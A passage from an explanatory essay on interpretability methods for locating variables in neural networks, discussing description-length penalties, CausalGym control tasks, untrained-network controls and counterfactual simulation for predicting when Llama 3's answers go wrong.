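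Description length seems to set the penalty, since it measures both the map and its mistakes in bits. If we store each adjustable number in 8 bits, the rotation takes 960 bits and the reversible network takes 44,800. The rotation also needs a list of its mistakes, which an efficient code can store in about 0.47 bits per intervention if the map is wrong 10% of the time.

| Number of interventions | Rotation plus its mistakes | Reversible network |
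|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5,650 bits | 44,800 bits |
| 1,280,000 | 601,000 bits | 44,800 bits |

The rotation gives the shorter description of 10,000 interventions, the size of the test set that Sutter and colleagues used. The reversible network gives the shorter description of 1,280,000, the size of their training set. The two descriptions are equally long at about 93,000 interventions, or at about 374,000 if we use 32 bits per number. Better codes can choose the precision automatically, but which description is shorter would still depend on the number of interventions. This is reasonable if the aim is to describe a set of results briefly, because a recurring mistake adds more to the description as the results accumulate. But it is a strange way to decide which variables the network has, because the network doesn't change when someone runs more tests.

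Description length does exclude the theorem's lookup table without an arbitrary threshold, provided every intervention uses a new base input. The table then needs at least one new entry for each intervention. Each entry takes at least as many bits as the yes-or-no answer it produces, so the table is never shorter than a plain list of the answers.

Geiger, Harding and Icard also give a reason to expect short descriptions to predict behaviour well. Researchers look for compact, general algorithms. There is evidence that training also favours compact solutions, and that some networks begin to generalize at about the time an algorithm replaces memorized answers in their hidden layers. If researchers and networks both tend towards compact solutions, they may arrive at similar ones. However, this argument applies only to the algorithm, and even a simple algorithm can need an enormous map from the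 network's activations to the algorithm's variables.

The untrained equality network is a harder case for any argument from compression. Flexible maps reached an IIA of over 80% there on new inputs, where guessing gives 50%. At exactly 80%, listing the mistakes takes about 0.72 bits per intervention, compared with 1 bit for listing every answer. Over 1,280,000 interventions this saves about 356,000 bits, so even a map that took 100,000 bits would shorten the total description. But the network had learned nothing, and the map most likely compared the objects itself. A short description can therefore result from computation in the map rather than in the network.

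### Control labels and untrained networks

Control tasks are meant to measure how much of a score comes from the search. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) adapted them to interventions, using 29 tasks on English grammar and Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one task, the base sentence begins "The author near the senators" and should continue with "is". The source begins "The authors near the senators" and should continue with "are". Replacing the base's value along the right direction with the source's value should make the model prefer "are" for the base sentence.

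The effect is the natural logarithm of an odds ratio. If the model favours "is" by 10 to 1 before the swap and "are" by 10 to 1 after it, the odds have changed by a factor of 100, and the effect is about 4.6. The control keeps the two groups of sentences but replaces the right answers with the arbitrary words "dog" and "give". The table compares distributed alignment search (DAS) with swaps along a linear probe's direction. The last two columns give the effect after subtracting the control.

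| Model size | DAS | Probe | DAS minus control | Probe minus control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 3.94 | 1.16 | 1.84 | 1.38 |
| 410 million | 10.24 | 3.69 | 3.96 | 4.20 |
| 6.9 billion | 9.95 | 3.42 | 2.48 | 3.79 |

(A figure can rise after the subtraction when swaps push the control answers slightly the wrong way.)

DAS has by far the largest effect, but the probe does better in the larger models once the control is subtracted. In the largest model, DAS could also have achieved at least three quarters of its average effect with "dog" and "give". This was possible even though the swaps changed only a single direction in each layer, so restricting the search to linear maps did not prevent it. Arora and colleagues conclude that much of the advantage of DAS comes from its access to the model's outputs during training. The probe learns only to separate the two groups of sentences, so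 it cannot search for a direction that forces a particular word.

Hewitt and Liang's control for probes gives the inputs arbitrary labels, so it measures whether a probe can memorize a distinction that the network doesn't make. CausalGym instead keeps a real distinction, such as singular and plural, and connects it to arbitrary outputs. This measures whether the search can build a connection that the network doesn't use, and the false grammar rule in *Parasite Features* rests on a connection of this kind. A model with a high control score may therefore still have the grammatical feature, but the score casts doubt on the claim that a successful swap shows how the model uses it.

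An untrained network is a stricter control because it has learned neither the distinction nor the connection. If the trained and untrained networks score differently, the score depends on something learned in training. But equal scores are hard to interpret. In the indirect object experiments, flexible maps reached the maximum score on the largest model both before and after training, yet testing on new names revealed a difference between the two.

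Researchers still use selectivity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents it as a check on probes and says that when selectivity is low, we can't tell whether a probe relied on spurious features. The same seems true of interventions. A large gap rules out the possibility that the search could have produced any result equally well, but a small gap doesn't settle whether it could have. Neither Hewitt and Liang nor Arora and colleagues say how large the gap must be to rule this out, and any threshold would be hard to justify.

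### Predicting when a model will be right

Controls compare scores on the same kind of input, but an explanation should also apply to new cases. Geiger, Harding and Icard give the example of a child who solves the hierarchical equality task with shapes and faces. If the child does this by judging each pair and then comparing the two judgements, we would expect the child to succeed with arrows too, provided the child can tell up from down. If the child failed, we would conclude that the original test had not shown this ability.

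The same reasoning gives a way to test maps on new inputs, which must reach the algorithm's variables through the network's own processing. If a map follows that processing, the variable should take the right value for an arrow, as it did for a face. A lookup table fails this test because it has no entry for the arrow. Geiger, Harding and Icard think this may partly justify the preference for linear maps, though they expect some networks to need maps with more complicated shapes.

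Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to use located variables for prediction. They mainly used the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 and tested it on five tasks: indirect objects, the price comparison from the Alpaca study, facts from RAVEL, exam questions from MMLU, and the instruction-following test UnlearnHP. They used rotations to find the variables on ordinary inputs, then changed the inputs in ways that should not affect how the task is solved, such as replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign. The model became less accurate, and they tried to predict which of its answers were wrong.

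They compared four methods:

- Confidence: use the probability that the model gave to its own answer.
- Correctness probing: train a linear probe on activations from right and wrong answers.
- Counterfactual simulation: take the variable's coordinates from the run on the new input and swap them into runs on familiar inputs. The more often the result matches the algorithm's prediction, the more likely the model's answer to the new input is to be right.
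- Value probing: measure how clearly the variable's coordinates belong to one of its known values.

In the price task, counterfactual simulation checks whether a comparison made in lira still works when moved into a run with dollars. If the lira sign has disturbed the comparison, these swaps should often give the wrong result.

Each score below is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. The confidence column shows the best of four versions. The probe uses the last token of the question.

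| Task and change | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices: another currency | 96% → 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Indirect objects: names from another language | 98% → 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| RAVEL: another language | 90% → 86% | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| RAVEL: other worked examples in the prompt | 90% → 78% | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| MMLU: distracting text | 65% → 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
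| UnlearnHP: reworded prompt | 97% → 92% | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten changes that Huang and colleagues tried, and they report an average improvement of 13.84% over earlier methods. The price task shows why testing on changed inputs matters. On ordinary prices, the probe scored 0.96 and counterfactual simulation 0.91. With another currency, the probe's score fell to 0.63 and counterfactual simulation's to 0.86.

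Knowing the variable's location was not enough to predict correctness reliably. A correctness probe trained on the price variable's own coordinates also scored 0.96 on ordinary prices, but fell to 0.69 with another currency. Counterfactual simulation does better because it checks whether the variable still has its usual effect. However, its score depended on how the researchers read the model's answer. When they scored the first few tokens instead of extracting the yes or no, it scored only 0.62 with another currency.

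Counterfactual simulation's advantage was largest for tasks with a well-understood algorithm. MMLU covers subjects from law to abstract algebra, and the only algorithm available for all of them describes the multiple-choice format. On ordinary MMLU questions, counterfactual simulation did slightly worse than confidence, 0.79 against 0.81.

### What successful prediction adds

Huang and colleagues also compared a variable's IIA with how well the variable predicted whether the model's answer was correct. The two generally rose together, but the relationship disappeared as IIA approached 100%. Some variables in early layers had a high IIA but still predicted poorly. The researchers think the model computes these variables easily, whether or not its final answer is right. For example, a model might identify a price correctly and then make a mistake in the comparison.

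They suggest that when two candidates for a variable have a similar IIA, we should prefer the one that predicts better. This is useful because it can distinguish between maps that interventions alone can't, and it requires no assumption about the encoding. But all their maps were rotations, so the experiments don't show whether a more flexible map would predict better or worse.

The prediction is also narrower than the one about the child, whom we expect to succeed with arrows before we see any attempt. Counterfactual simulation requires running the model on the new input, then many more times with swaps. It can flag an answer as probably wrong, but it doesn't forecast the model's answer from the algorithm alone. The experiments also change only the inputs, so they don't show what a located variable tells us about a model after further training.

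A correct map can fail to predict new cases because the network itself doesn't generalize. The hand-built equality network runs the both-equalities algorithm on zeros and ones but gives wrong answers on some other numbers. Its map is simple and correctly describes what the network does on the inputs it was built for, so these wrong answers are not a reason to reject the map.

Some maps predict new cases without describing anything the network learned. The maps for untrained equality networks, for example, worked on objects that the search had never used. This success is weaker evidence because the new objects came from the same range as the old ones. A different kind of input would make a harder test, but how different it should be depends on what the explanation will be used for. The philosopher Nicholas Shea has argued that we may say a network represents something only if the representation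 is central to how the network generalizes. Geiger, Harding and Icard find this requirement sensible when the aim is to predict behaviour on a broad task, but they don't include it in their definition of implementation.

### An algorithm whose map is still missing

For the algorithm that uses the identity of the first argument, there is good reason to think that a suitable map exists in the trained equality network, but the searches found none that works on new inputs. Rotations scored about 50%, so someone who accepts only linear maps has little reason to take this algorithm seriously, even if a later search finds a non-linear map.

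If complex maps are penalized, whether the network counts as running the algorithm depends on the length of the shortest suitable map, which nobody knows. The existence theorem gives no useful upper limit, because its lookup table is longer than a list of the answers. In the one apparent success, reversible networks trained on 1,000 examples matched over 99% of the algorithm's answers, but the map was also longer than the list of answers. At 8 bits each, its 5,600 numbers take 44,800 bits, about 45 times the 1,000 bits needed to list 1,000 yes-or-no answers.

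Controls can't help here, because the real score is already at chance level. Predicting the network's ordinary answers doesn't help either, because all three equality algorithms give the same answers. Only a prediction about the copied object could support this algorithm over the others, and making that prediction requires the missing map.

Linearity is the only one of these proposals that gives a sharp cut-off, but the read-out argument justifies it only as a rule about what the next layer can use in one step. Description length gives a principled reason to exclude lookup tables, but the choice among shorter maps still depends on the amount of data. Controls and prediction can rank maps, but neither provides a threshold. Geiger, Harding and Icard expect the right restrictions to differ between brains and artificial networks, and between tasks.

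If someone does find a map for identity of the first argument using a larger reversible network, they would also need to run the same search on an untrained network and test the map on objects from a part of the range that the search never used. A high IIA on familiar objects should not be treated as sufficient evidence by itself.
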